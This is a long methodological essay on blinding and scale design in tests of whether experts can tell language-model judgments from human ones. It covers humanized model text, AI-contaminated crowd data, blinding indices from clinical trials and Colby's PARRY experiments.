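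Garcia and colleagues made a third set by having davinci-003 "humanize" each of davinci-002's justifications. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language without abstract concepts, stay under 120 characters, make an occasional spelling mistake, and imitate the length and phrasing of three human examples. The model made too many mistakes, so the researchers used software to correct about a fifth of them. After that, the disguised justifications no longer differed significantly from people's in length or number of errors.

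Among 77 further participants, detection fell below 60% but stayed above chance. People still wrote "I" more often than the model did, and participants noticed. Participants also still treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, although these no longer distinguished the two sources. They still correctly treated words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as a sign of the model, and an experimenter could hardly remove those words without changing the argument.

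The disguise may have changed the arguments. In the personal dilemmas, participants agreed with the models' original answers more than with people's, but they had no such preference once the justifications were humanized. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the quality of the language affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. The evidence is not very strong, because the original preference was statistically significant only for davinci-003, while the humanized answers came from davinci-002. But cutting a justification to 120 characters and removing its abstract concepts certainly changes it. The humanized justifications were also partly another model's work, so judges were no longer assessing davinci-002 alone.

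### When the model disguises itself

Experimenters can also tell the model to sound human. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with relationship advice in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*. In their third experiment, 360 people wrote to an imaginary friend whose relationship was in trouble, and GPT-4 wrote the same number of texts under the same instructions. Some instructions asked only for advice, while others added that readers would try to guess the source and that the goal was to come across as human. Another 350 people rated the texts from 1 (definitely AI-generated) to 5 (definitely human-written). Each text received about three ratings, which Kleinberg and colleagues averaged.

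They measured how well the ratings separated the two sources with the AUC, or "area under the curve". To draw the curve, one picks a cut-off, say 3.5, and treats every text rated above it as human. One then plots the share of human texts this rule labels correctly against the share of model texts it wrongly labels human, and repeats this for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen human text is rated higher than a randomly chosen model text, counting a tie as half. It is 1 if the ratings separate the sources perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

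Suppose three human texts have ratings of 5, 4 and 2, and three model texts have ratings of 4, 2 and 1. Of the nine possible pairs of a human text and a model text, the human text has the higher rating in six, the model text has the higher rating in one, and two are tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Adding a point to every rating would not change the AUC, so it measures how well judges distinguish the sources, regardless of how readily they call texts human.

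The AUC was 0.88 with the plain instructions, 0.69 when the writers were told to sound human, and 0.70 when they were told to avoid sounding like a language model. It fell by similar amounts in two earlier experiments, from 0.83 to 0.62 and from 0.88 to 0.63. Almost all of the change came from the model, because people told to sound human scored no higher than people who weren't. These figures also overstate how well an individual reader does, since an average of three ratings is more reliable than one.

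To sound human, GPT-4 mainly wrote more informally. It replaced "dear friend" with "hey", used fewer long words and referred to itself more. But it still made only about one spelling mistake per thousand words, compared with seven for people, and used less common words than they did. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated how well each of these features would distinguish GPT-4's writing from people's on its own.

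| What separates the texts | AUC, plain instructions | AUC, instructions to sound human |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings (three experiments) | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Rate of spelling mistakes | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| How common the words are | 0.96 | 0.92 |

When the model's text was meant to sound human, a count of spelling mistakes identified the source better than the readers did, and a measure of word frequency did far better. The readers' ratings hardly depended on spelling mistakes, whereas Garcia and colleagues' participants did rely on typing errors. Experimenters can't assume that judges will overlook a telltale sign because other judges did, so it is safer to measure such signs directly before the test.

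A test of plain judgments can't hide the source by telling the model to sound human, but a drier task may help. In their second experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 describe a troubled relationship without giving advice. The AUC was only 0.60 even with plain instructions, and the instruction to sound human made no significant difference. A sentence explaining why "cake apple" makes little sense is probably closer to such a description than to advice.

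Adding warmth would be a mistake too. When Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4o to show empathy, readers found its advice more empathetic but less human, rating it 2.62 on average for humanness instead of 3.02. A developer can therefore make a model seem more empathetic but less human, even though Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that users' ratings of empathy and human-like qualities went together.

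### What a belief about the source does to a rating

Hiding the source is worthwhile only if knowing it would change judges' ratings. Garcia and colleagues found that participants agreed less with answers they thought came from AI. This held in all three kinds of scenario when the researchers combined the two original sets, and humanizing the justifications did not remove it. But the cause is unclear. Participants may have rejected an answer because they thought a machine had written it, or they may have attributed it to a machine because they disagreed with it. The question about the source also came first, so some participants who had just answered "AI" may have rated the answer lower to be consistent.

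To settle the direction of cause, experimenters have to assign people's beliefs at random. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) did this with beliefs about a model's quality. Each of 162 people worked with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, each person read a page that introduced the model accurately, as a better one from the same company, or as a worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

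Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After they used it to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms, the gap was smaller but had not closed. The quality of their work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model they had actually used, not on the description.

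This experiment shows that a description can change ratings of the same system, and that direct experience does not fully correct the error. A judge with a sheet of forty ratings has much less experience to go on than someone who has completed three tasks with a model. The experiment compared better and worse models, not people and machines, so it does not show how much a psychologist would mark down an answer labelled "AI".

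The briefing can bias judges' guesses about the source even if every sheet is anonymous. If it mentions that one source is the most advanced model on the market, judges may expect sensible ratings from the machine and attribute strange ones to people. The experimenters should leave out the model's name and reputation, and give all judges the same briefing.

### Human answers that came from a machine

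Hiding the source doesn't help if the experimenters are wrong about it. Participants in paid online studies can have a language model write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in a survey about drones and privacy that 250 Americans took in July and August 2025. Their software recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin suspected anyone who copied a question and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI.

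These rules flagged 8% of the participants who took the basic five-minute survey on the recruitment site Prolific, and 83.7% of those who took it on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and each group had only about 50 people, but the difference is too large for sampling error to explain.

The effect on a blind test can be large. Take a judge who correctly identifies 80% of real human sheets and 80% of model sheets, and suppose that a share c of the supposedly human sheets came from a model of the same kind. The judge will call most of those "model", and the experimenters will count these correct verdicts as mistakes. The judge's apparent accuracy on the "human" sheets is then

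0.80 × (1 − c) + 0.20 × c

Consider a judge who sees equal numbers of human and model answers and labels 80% of each correctly. If a model actually wrote 8% of the supposedly human answers, the judge will label about 75% of that group as human, and the judge's overall score will fall from 80% to 78%. If a model wrote 83.7% of them, those figures will be about 30% and 55%. In the second case, the experimenters might conclude that the model they are testing is almost indistinguishable from people, when they had mostly been comparing it with another model.

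AI contamination can look different in ratings than in written answers, because people can give a rating with a click. The suspected AI users did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct against 90.9%), though current chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of them used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. Such participants would give careless ratings with polished explanations, so their responses would not resemble those of either an attentive person or a model.

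Excluding human sheets because they sound like AI makes the test too easy for judges, since the remaining people will look less like a model than people really do. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the answers suspected of coming from AI were longer (a median of 31 words against 12 on one question) and more alike. When asked the shape of a red ball, most of the suspected AI users said it was a sphere or spherical, while most other people said "round" or "circle". Evidence of how the participant produced the answer, such as a record of pasting, does not have this problem.

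Preventing AI use is difficult online. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI appeared to do so, compared with four people (8%) in the basic survey, but a difference that small could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for another group. At least 27.5% of that group may have used a model anyway, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A record of pasting also wouldn't detect an AI agent that operates the browser on its own. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants, but they collected their data before these tools were widely available. Supervising people in a room is more reliable, but it makes the comparison sample smaller and more local.

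### Model answers that people picked

Experimenters can also spoil the comparison by choosing which of the model's answers the judges see. In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3 with people on making plans, such as how to get a sofa onto a roof, and on explaining unusual events. They collected 30 answers from GPT-3 for each prompt. First, 370 people rated how plausible it was that a human had written each one, from 1 to 7. The researchers kept only answers that scored above 2, and ended up with 20 per prompt. Another 393 people then rated the quality of human and GPT-3 answers without knowing which was which.

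Collins and colleagues screened GPT-3's answers to remove garbled text and give the model the fairest chance. The screening didn't undermine their main conclusion, because people's answers still received higher ratings in every condition. But in a test of human-likeness, it would remove the answers that judges are supposed to catch. If GPT-3 had done as well as people, nobody could have said whether this was typical of the model or a result of the selection.

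A rule for discarding answers can hide a difference between people and models even when it applies equally to both. Garcia and colleagues discarded every answer that did not settle on yes or no. This removed 58 of the 3,600 answers in the davinci-002 set but 180 in the davinci-003 set. Both sets apparently contained the same people's answers, so davinci-003 presumably avoided a decision more often than davinci-002, and participants never saw this. Experimenters should therefore write their rules for discarding answers in advance and report how many answers they discarded from each source.

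### Measuring whether the blinding held

Researchers who run drug trials often check the blinding by asking patients which treatment they think they received. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed summarising the replies in an index that runs from −1 to 1. For the answers from one source, it is

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all replies, including "don't know"

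The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. If judges see 50 of the model's answers and say "model" for 25, "human" for 15 and "don't know" for 10, the index for the model's answers is (25 − 15) / 50 = 0.20.

To interpret this figure, the experimenters also need the index for people's answers. Here are two panels of judges who gave identical verdicts on the model's answers:

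| | "Model" | "Human" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 model answers, either panel | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 50 human answers, panel A | 15 | 25 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 50 human answers, panel B | 25 | 15 | 10 | −0.20 |

Panel A can partly tell the sources apart. Panel B says "model" as often for people's answers as for the model's, so it can't tell them apart and is just suspicious. The two indices add up to 0.40 for panel A and 0 for panel B.

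*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives an example from an acupuncture trial. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, for a blinding index of 1, but 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also guessed that theirs was real, for an index of −0.81. Because nearly everyone made the same guess, the guesses revealed little about which treatment a patient had received.

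As a rule of thumb, researchers accept an index between −0.2 and 0.2, or more leniently between −0.3 and 0.3, as a sign of adequate blinding. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these limits ad hoc and advise reporting the uncertainty instead. If p is the share of right guesses, q the share of wrong ones and n the number of replies, the standard error is

√{[p + q − (p − q)²] / n}

For the 50 model answers, the standard error is √(0.76 / 50), or about 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. This result is compatible with both perfect blinding and judges who recognise the model quite often. The formula assumes that the replies are independent, which is probably false if the same few judges gave them all.

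A large trial can detect even a small failure of blinding. The cardiologists who reviewed the heart measurements guessed the source correctly in 32.3% of 3,495 cases and wrongly in 24.2%, and were unsure in the rest. These counts give a blinding index of 0.075 for the AI system and 0.088 for the sonographers (the article's text swaps the two). Both are well inside the usual limits, but neither confidence interval includes 0, so the cardiologists could evidently tell the sources apart a little.

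Bang's index gives most weight to definite guesses because someone may answer "don't know" only to appear balanced, as *New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes of Imperfectly Blinded Controlled Clinical Trials* explains. Researchers can also increase the number of these replies by suggesting that people choose "don't know" unless they are quite sure, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. If the judges had guessed on the 10 model answers they marked "don't know", the index could have been anywhere from 0 (if every guess was wrong) to 0.40 (if every guess was right).

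Experimenters can check whether people who answer "don't know" really have no idea by asking them to guess anyway. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in which 165 patients on the drug made a guess after first saying they didn't know. Of these, 79 guessed the drug and 86 guessed the placebo, a nearly even split that suggests they didn't know.

Carrying the index over from medicine raises a more basic problem. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* warns that correct guesses during or after a trial don't clearly indicate bias, because patients may have guessed from a real effect of the treatment. In a test of human-likeness, judges are supposed to recognise the model if its judgments are strange. A high index could therefore mean that the blinding failed or that the judges did their job well.

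Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by asking judges for their reasons and by calculating, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, how well length, spelling and word frequency separate the sources by themselves. If length alone gives an AUC of 0.90, the judges may have identified the source without using the ratings. Experimenters could then check whether judges can still tell human and model sheets apart when the sheets are of similar length. This safeguard is only partial, since judges may use a feature that nobody measured.

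### Why the guess comes last

Judges who both rate the answers and guess their source should give their ratings first. A judge who has just guessed that the answers came from a model may find them odd for that reason. Garcia and colleagues' order of questions could have had this effect, whereas the modified moral Turing test avoided it by mentioning a computer only after participants had compared the answers.

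Medical studies have asked judges to guess the source both before and after making their assessments. The cardiologists guessed after each assessment. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists first guessed whether an AI system or a junior colleague had produced the diagnostic material, then made their own diagnosis. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in 48.3%. Their guesses were close to chance, but guessing first could still have affected their diagnoses, because even a wrong belief that a machine produced the material may change how someone treats it.

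If judges guess the source last, their guess may depend on the rating they gave. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) used two trials of a fertility procedure in which some women received a sham version. They randomly assigned 278 women to guess their treatment either soon after the procedure or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Among the late guessers who had received the real procedure, all nine who were pregnant guessed that they had received it, compared with about half of those who were not. The trials found no evidence that the procedure affected pregnancy, so the women seem to have been guessing from the outcome. A judge who has just given a sheet a low rating may likewise conclude that it came from the model.

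For most purposes this is the lesser problem, because it affects the check on the blinding, not the ratings. It still matters whether judges guess after every sheet or at the end. After guessing the source of the first sheet, a judge will probably read the second with that question in mind. Lensen and colleagues mention that repeated questions in trials may similarly encourage participants to work out which treatment they received. It is therefore better for judges to rate all the sheets, hand in the ratings, and then go through the sheets again to guess. The second reading takes time, and judges may remember their ratings. If there are enough judges, one group can rate and another can guess, so that neither task influences the other. But the experimenters then can't tell whether the judges who recognised the model rated it lower.

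## What to ask the experts: which is the machine, or ratings on several scales

Experimenters can ask judges to guess which answers came from a machine. Alternatively, judges can rate all the answers on several scales, and the experimenters can compare the ratings of the machine's answers with those of the human answers. Kenneth Colby called these the machine question and the dimension question. Between 1971 and 1973 he tried both on PARRY, a program that he and his colleagues at Stanford University had built to imitate a paranoid patient. His tests appear to be the earliest in which mental-health experts judged a program blind.

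### How PARRY produced its replies

Unlike a language model, PARRY chose its replies from lists of sentences that its programmers had written. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) explains how it chose them. The program first searched the interviewer's message for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult, or a remark such as "You belong in a hospital", raised a number labelled anger. A physical threat, such as a mention of electric shocks, raised a number labelled fear. A third number, mistrust, depended on the other two, and harmless messages lowered all three.

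PARRY then picked a sentence that suited the message, the topic and its three numbers for anger, fear and mistrust. If an insult had raised anger to a high level while the other two were moderate, it might reply "Do you know what you are doing?" When it recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or started a new one.

The weak version of the program simulated only suspicion. The strong version also simulated delusions about the Mafia, and its simulated anger, fear and mistrust rose faster.

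### Rating paranoia without knowing about a program

Before the tests, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) decided that they would consider the simulation successful if psychiatrists using a diagnostic interview could not tell its paranoid behaviour from a person's.

Colby and his colleagues chose to simulate paranoia partly because psychiatrists agree about it. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) puts that agreement at 85 to 95%. In Turing's original game, the judge has to decide which player is the woman, and Colby objected that nobody is an expert on how womanly a typed answer is.

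In this first test, eight psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype. One was PARRY and the other was a patient whom hospital staff had diagnosed as paranoid. Half the sessions began with the program. A computer stored each message and then typed it at a steady speed, so the psychiatrists could not use typing rhythm to identify the program. Colby's team told them that the teletype was there to remove cues such as tone of voice, and did not mention a simulation. The team had learned that judges who know about a program try to expose it instead of asking about the patient's condition. Some of the psychiatrists suspected a program anyway.

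After every reply, the psychiatrist rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed so far, and explained the ratings aloud. These comments show how easily a specialist can mistake a program's failure for a symptom. When one psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?", the strong version replied "Shouldn't I be?", and the psychiatrist remarked only that the question hadn't worked very well. When PARRY later failed to answer a question about the underworld, the same psychiatrist suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. In earlier informal trials, three clinicians had diagnosed brain damage. Colby's team traced these diagnoses to PARRY's poor understanding of what the clinicians had typed.

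The team then sent transcripts to 105 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory. Each received an interview with PARRY, an interview by the same psychiatrist with a paranoid patient, and an interview with a patient who was not paranoid. Thirty-three returned their ratings. They gave the patient who was not paranoid almost all zeros, so the teletype format alone did not make an interview look paranoid.

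The eight interviewers and 33 readers produced 41 pairs of final ratings. Six were ties. PARRY received the higher rating in 15 of the other 35, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 59%. Because this range includes 50%, Colby and colleagues concluded that PARRY was a good simulation of a paranoid patient. The results for the separate versions suggest otherwise:

| Version | PARRY more paranoid | Tie | Patient more paranoid |
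|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

The strong version seemed more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 13 untied pairs, and the weak version in only 4 of 22. The 43% averages two large differences in opposite directions, so Colby's team could have raised or lowered it substantially by using one version more often. The result shows that psychiatrists could tell a more paranoid program from a less paranoid one, which the team had also wanted to test. But even a perfect tie would have meant only that PARRY and the patients were equally paranoid, not that PARRY seemed human in other ways.

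### The machine question and the random replies

Colby's team did not expect the question of which patient was the machine to be useful. They asked it to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in artificial intelligence, according to *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1975). The team sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, this time telling them that one of the two patients was a computer model. Because psychiatrists knew little about computers, the team also sent the same pairs to 100 computer scientists.

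A printed example shows what the task was like. The patient believed that the Hell's Angels, a motorcycle gang, had a contract out to kill him. PARRY's replies included complaints that people stared at it and that gangsters had too much power. When the psychiatrist asked why people stared, PARRY replied "What about my looks?" The patient also gave a puzzling reply when told that it was nice to have reassuring parents. He asked what "reassuring" meant.

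For the decisive test, Colby's team then wrote a version of PARRY that used the same sentences but picked them at random, whatever the interviewer had said. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the team sent the transcripts, paired with interviews of real patients, to another 200 psychiatrists.

| Judges | Program | Replies | Correct guesses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 of 100 | 21 (51%) | 36 to 67% |
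| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 of 100 | 32 (48%) | 36 to 60% |
| Psychiatrists | Random version | 69 of 200 | 34 (49%) | 37 to 61% |

For the random version, *Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter by Colby, gives an interval of 39 to 63%, which fits the 35 wrong guesses. The table gives the interval for the 34 right guesses. Both intervals include 50%.

The program in the last row ignores every question, so it does not resemble a patient in conversation, yet it passed as easily as PARRY. Without that row, the results would look like a success for PARRY. Colby concluded that the test was weak. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974), he added that nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, so people accept almost anything as human. The topic probably made this worse, since psychiatrists expect some paranoid patients to be incoherent. Judges of phrase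 ratings would have fewer ways to explain a strange answer, but they could still attribute it to a bored or careless volunteer.

A test of phrase ratings could include a similar control. The random version kept PARRY's sentences but broke their connection with the questions. Experimenters can do the same by shuffling a model's forty ratings among the forty phrases. The sheet then contains as many 0s and 4s as before, but "computer programmer" may get a 0 and "goat sky" a 4. The written explanations would reveal the shuffling, so experimenters would have to leave them off all the sheets in this part of the test. If the judges take the shuffled sheets for human as often as the model's original sheets, their failure to spot the model is not evidence that its judgments are human-like.

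### What twelve scales exposed

To collect ratings on several scales, Colby's team sent pairs of transcripts to 400 more psychiatrists (Colby and Hilf, 1973, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*). The psychiatrists rated every reply by PARRY and by the patient on four of twelve scales that psychiatrists commonly use to assess patients.

Because each psychiatrist rated both transcripts, Colby and Hilf could subtract PARRY's average from the patient's for each judge, which removes the effect of some judges being harsher than others. They then divided the mean difference by its standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary by chance. For thought disorder (disorganised thinking), the calculation was

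t = −1.49 / 0.41 ≈ −3.6

A value this far from zero would rarely occur by chance. These are the mean ratings on six of the scales:

| Scale | Patients | PARRY | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought disorder | 2.29 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Anger | 2.03 | 2.96 | Yes |
| Suspiciousness | 2.87 | 4.33 | Yes |
| Delusions | 3.06 | 1.51 | Yes |
| Ideas of reference (seeing ordinary events as aimed at oneself) | 2.33 | 1.78 | No |
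| Organic brain syndrome (signs of brain damage) | 0.84 | 1.11 | No |

PARRY also scored significantly higher on linguistic noncomprehension (failing to understand what the interviewer said), bizarreness and mistrust, but did not differ significantly on fear, depression or mania. With twelve scales, one difference could easily have reached the usual 5% level by chance, but all seven significant differences reached the 1% level. Some of the seven overlap, though. Suspiciousness and mistrust are nearly the same thing, so a judge who rated PARRY high on one would probably rate it high on the other.

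The lack of a difference on mania and depression means little, because these were the two scales on which the psychiatrists did not agree significantly with one another. When judges disagree about what they are rating, their ratings can fail to show a real difference between patient and program.

The ratings also distinguished the random version from the patients. Its mean rating for thought disorder was 5.94, compared with 2.99 for the patients in the same test, and psychiatrists rated it significantly more bizarre and less able to understand. They also rated it significantly worse than PARRY on thought disorder and bizarreness. *Validation* places PARRY between the random version and the patients on all three scales and describes it as significantly better than the random version. However, Colby and Hilf's comparison found no significant difference between the two programs in linguistic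 noncomprehension. This is surprising because the random version understood nothing. Either PARRY didn't understand much more, or psychiatrists cannot easily judge understanding from a transcript.

Psychiatrists saw these clear differences but still guessed the source no better than chance, probably in part because naming the machine takes more knowledge than rating thought disorder. A psychiatrist can rate thought disorder by noticing that one of the two patients is less coherent, but has to know whether machines are less coherent than paranoid patients to tell which one is the machine. Few psychiatrists in 1973 had any basis for an opinion on that.

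The other reason is that the scales collected far more information. A judge gives one guess when asked which is the machine, but dozens of numbers when rating every reply on four scales. Some of the scales' advantage may therefore come from the number of ratings rather than the kind of question.

Colby preferred the scales because they helped him decide what to repair. The ratings showed that PARRY needed to understand more of what people typed, whereas a psychiatrist's wrong guess gave him nothing to work on. The scales could also measure progress. In a later test, raters gave an improved version, PARRY2, a mean of 5.48 for linguistic comprehension, compared with 5.25 for its predecessor and 7.42 for the patients. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap. Asking judges to pick out the machine could not have detected this improvement, because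 they were already guessing at chance.

He also did not want PARRY to score high on everything. A good simulation of paranoia should match paranoid patients on suspiciousness, for example, but should not appear to have brain damage.

### Weak points in the design

The biggest problem is that there were so few patients. *Validation* reports three, one of whom took part six times. The 1971 account reports four, one of whom took part four times, but if each of the others took part once, only the later figures in *Validation* add up to eight interviews. The psychiatrists were therefore mostly comparing PARRY with one person. Two of the printed interviews are with the same patient, who feared that the Hell's Angels would kill him, and his fears alone could explain why the patients as a group scored higher than PARRY on delusions.

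Colby's team also did not compare the patients with one another, and two real patients might well differ on seven of twelve scales too. A difference between a program and a person is evidence against human-likeness only if it is larger than the differences common between people. A test of phrase ratings therefore needs sheets from many volunteers, and the experimenters should check how much those sheets differ on each scale before they look at the model's.

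The program and the patients took part under different conditions. An assistant corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors before their messages reached PARRY, which could not handle misspellings. Messages to the patients went through uncorrected. The team did not consider the corrections important, but they helped only the program. PARRY also accepted just one sentence at a time. In the two transcripts that Colby and Hilf printed in 1972, the psychiatrist sends the patient a two-sentence message but sends PARRY only one sentence at a time. An alert reader could have identified the program from the psychiatrist's half of the conversation.

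The test was not double-blind in the relevant sense. Hilf, who had helped to develop PARRY, sat beside each psychiatrist during both interviews. Colby sat with the patients and typed for those who couldn't type. He asked them to use their own words, but after years of writing PARRY's replies, he could easily have shortened or tidied the patients' replies to resemble them.

Many of the psychiatrists who received transcripts never replied. The response rate was 31% for the paranoia ratings, 41% for the machine question about PARRY and 35% for the one about the random version. Between 36 and about 43 psychiatrists rated PARRY on each of the twelve scales, so roughly 120 of the 400 seem to have sent back usable ratings. Those who replied may have been more interested in the task or less busy than those who didn't, and it is hard to say how this affected the results. The transcripts also came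 from very few conversations. All 69 guesses about the random version were based on interviews by just two psychiatrists, so the confidence interval in the table is too narrow.

Finally, the psychiatrists and computer scientists who were looking for a machine could not question it. They had only transcripts, and the eight interviewers, who could ask anything, did not know about the program. Colby and Hilf thought the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who conducted the interviews themselves, and they admitted that PARRY would fail such a test. They did not run one because finding enough judges would have taken a lot of work for little information. Judges of phrase ratings cannot ask questions either, which is one more reason to also give them shuffled sheets.

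### Recent panels that rated quality

Two recent studies asked mental-health professionals to rate AI-generated text on several scales without knowing its source. The scales in both studies measured the quality of the text rather than how human it seemed.

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts rate 18 counselling sessions in Japanese. Models from 2024 played both counsellor and client. The three AI counsellors were GPT-4 Turbo with minimal instructions, GPT-4 Turbo with a detailed procedure, and Claude 3 Opus with the same procedure. The experts knew them only as Moon, Star and Sun. They rated each session from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership, overall quality and two skills from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change.

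The scales separated the counsellors well. On overall quality, for instance, GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.22 with the procedure and 2.39 without it. But each label stood for the same counsellor throughout the study. The experts rated three or four sets of sessions on average, so someone who had disliked the counsellor labelled Moon in the first set could expect to dislike it in the next. New labels for every set would have prevented this.

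Individual experts agreed poorly with one another. On four of the scales, the reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.20 to 0.26, so averaging was essential. Kiuchi and colleagues report a reliability of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings, which matches what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for all 15 experts. A typical session had only nine ratings, and for nine the formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76.

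On the fifth scale, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.03. This scale measured how well the counsellor responded to the client's arguments against changing, but the simulated clients hardly ever resisted. Even good judges can't rate a quality they have no chance to see. A scale for how people handle ambiguous phrases would fail for the same reason if all the phrases were clear.

The experts rated how natural the *client* seemed, which was the closest the study came to a rating of human-likeness. The average was 4.65 out of 10, and the experts described the clients as compliant, formal and repetitive. But the study had no human clients for comparison. Transcripts of real clients might have scored 8, or not much more than 5 if the experts found typed counselling unnatural in general.

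For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 messages from people seeking support. Each message had ten replies, one from a person and nine from models such as GPT-4o, and the experts did not know which was which. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on seven scales, including guidance, safety and empathy. GPT-4o had the highest average of the nine models, at 4.76, and Qwen-3-4B the lowest, at 3.64.

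The experts took five to ten minutes to give the 70 ratings needed for each set of ten replies, or about four to nine seconds per rating. The reported total of 80 to 170 hours is enough for only one reading of each set, which suggests that the experts divided the messages between them. If so, we cannot tell from their ratings whether they agreed. The safety scale also left little room for differences at the top, where the three best models scored 4.95 or 4.96. ChatGPT had reworded the material in one of the three collections that supplied the human replies. This would be a bigger problem in a test of human-likeness than in a study of quality, because some of the "human" replies would be partly machine-written.

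Experimenters could use scales like these to measure human-likeness, but the best score would then be the one closest to the human average, not the highest. On empathy, GPT-4o averaged 4.60, the highest of the nine models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 3.82. If the human replies had, hypothetically, averaged 3.8, GPT-4o's score would have been the least human-like of the nine.

### Scales for semantic judgments

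Colby could borrow scales that psychiatrists already used for patients. Psychologists have no standard set for judging a sheet of phrase ratings, so experimenters would have to write their own. These are some possibilities, each running from 0 to 9:

| Scale | What the judge rates | How a model might differ from people |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpectedness | How surprising each rating would be from a volunteer | Very few surprises, or surprises on phrases that people find easy |
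| Coherence | Whether one person could plausibly have given all these ratings | "Hen party" is familiar but "stag night" is nonsense |
| Fit | How well each explanation accounts for its rating | A sensible explanation follows a rating that contradicts it |
| Personal detail | How much the explanations draw on particular experiences | General statements that anyone could have made |
| Hesitation | How much doubt the explanations express about each phrase | Equal confidence about clear and ambiguous phrases |
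| Fatigue | How much less care the later answers show | No decline over forty phrases |
| Polish | How fluent and correct the writing is | Fewer errors |

None of these scales mentions a machine, so the experimenters don't have to tell the judges that a model took part. The polish scale helps separate differences in writing from differences in judgment. If the model's sheets differ from people's on polish but hardly at all on the other scales, the judges have noticed only a difference in writing.

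Before the main test, other experts from the same field should try the scales on people's sheets and shuffled ones. This pilot would show on which scales the experts agree and on which their ratings depend on the judgments themselves. For example, they should rate shuffled sheets as much more unexpected. The experimenters can then reword or drop the scales that fail. Seven scales are also a lot for one person to apply to forty phrases. Colby reduced the load by giving each group of judges only some of the scales.

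To compare the sources on a scale, the experimenters can calculate

difference = (model's mean − people's mean) / standard deviation of people's sheets

Suppose people's sheets average 3.0 for unexpectedness with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the model's sheets average 1.2. The difference is −1.2 standard deviations, so the model is more predictable than most people. The differences from all the scales should not be averaged into one score for human-likeness, because positive and negative differences can cancel. A model that was too predictable and too hesitant could score near zero, as the strong and weak versions of PARRY did when Colby's team combined them.

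Judges should rate individual answers where they can, as well as the whole sheet, because overall impressions are slow to change. The psychiatrist whose questions the strong version failed to answer gave the patient an overall rating of 9, the maximum, after the sixth reply and never lowered it, although several later replies scored only 1 or 2. Another psychiatrist remarked that nothing seemed to lower the rating. If one odd answer has a similarly lasting effect on a judge of phrase ratings, the order of the phrases will affect the verdict, so the order should vary from judge to judge.

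After the experts have finished their ratings, it is still worth asking them which judgments came from the machine, because they can base their guess on anything on the sheet, including features the scales don't cover. Their reasons may then suggest new scales.

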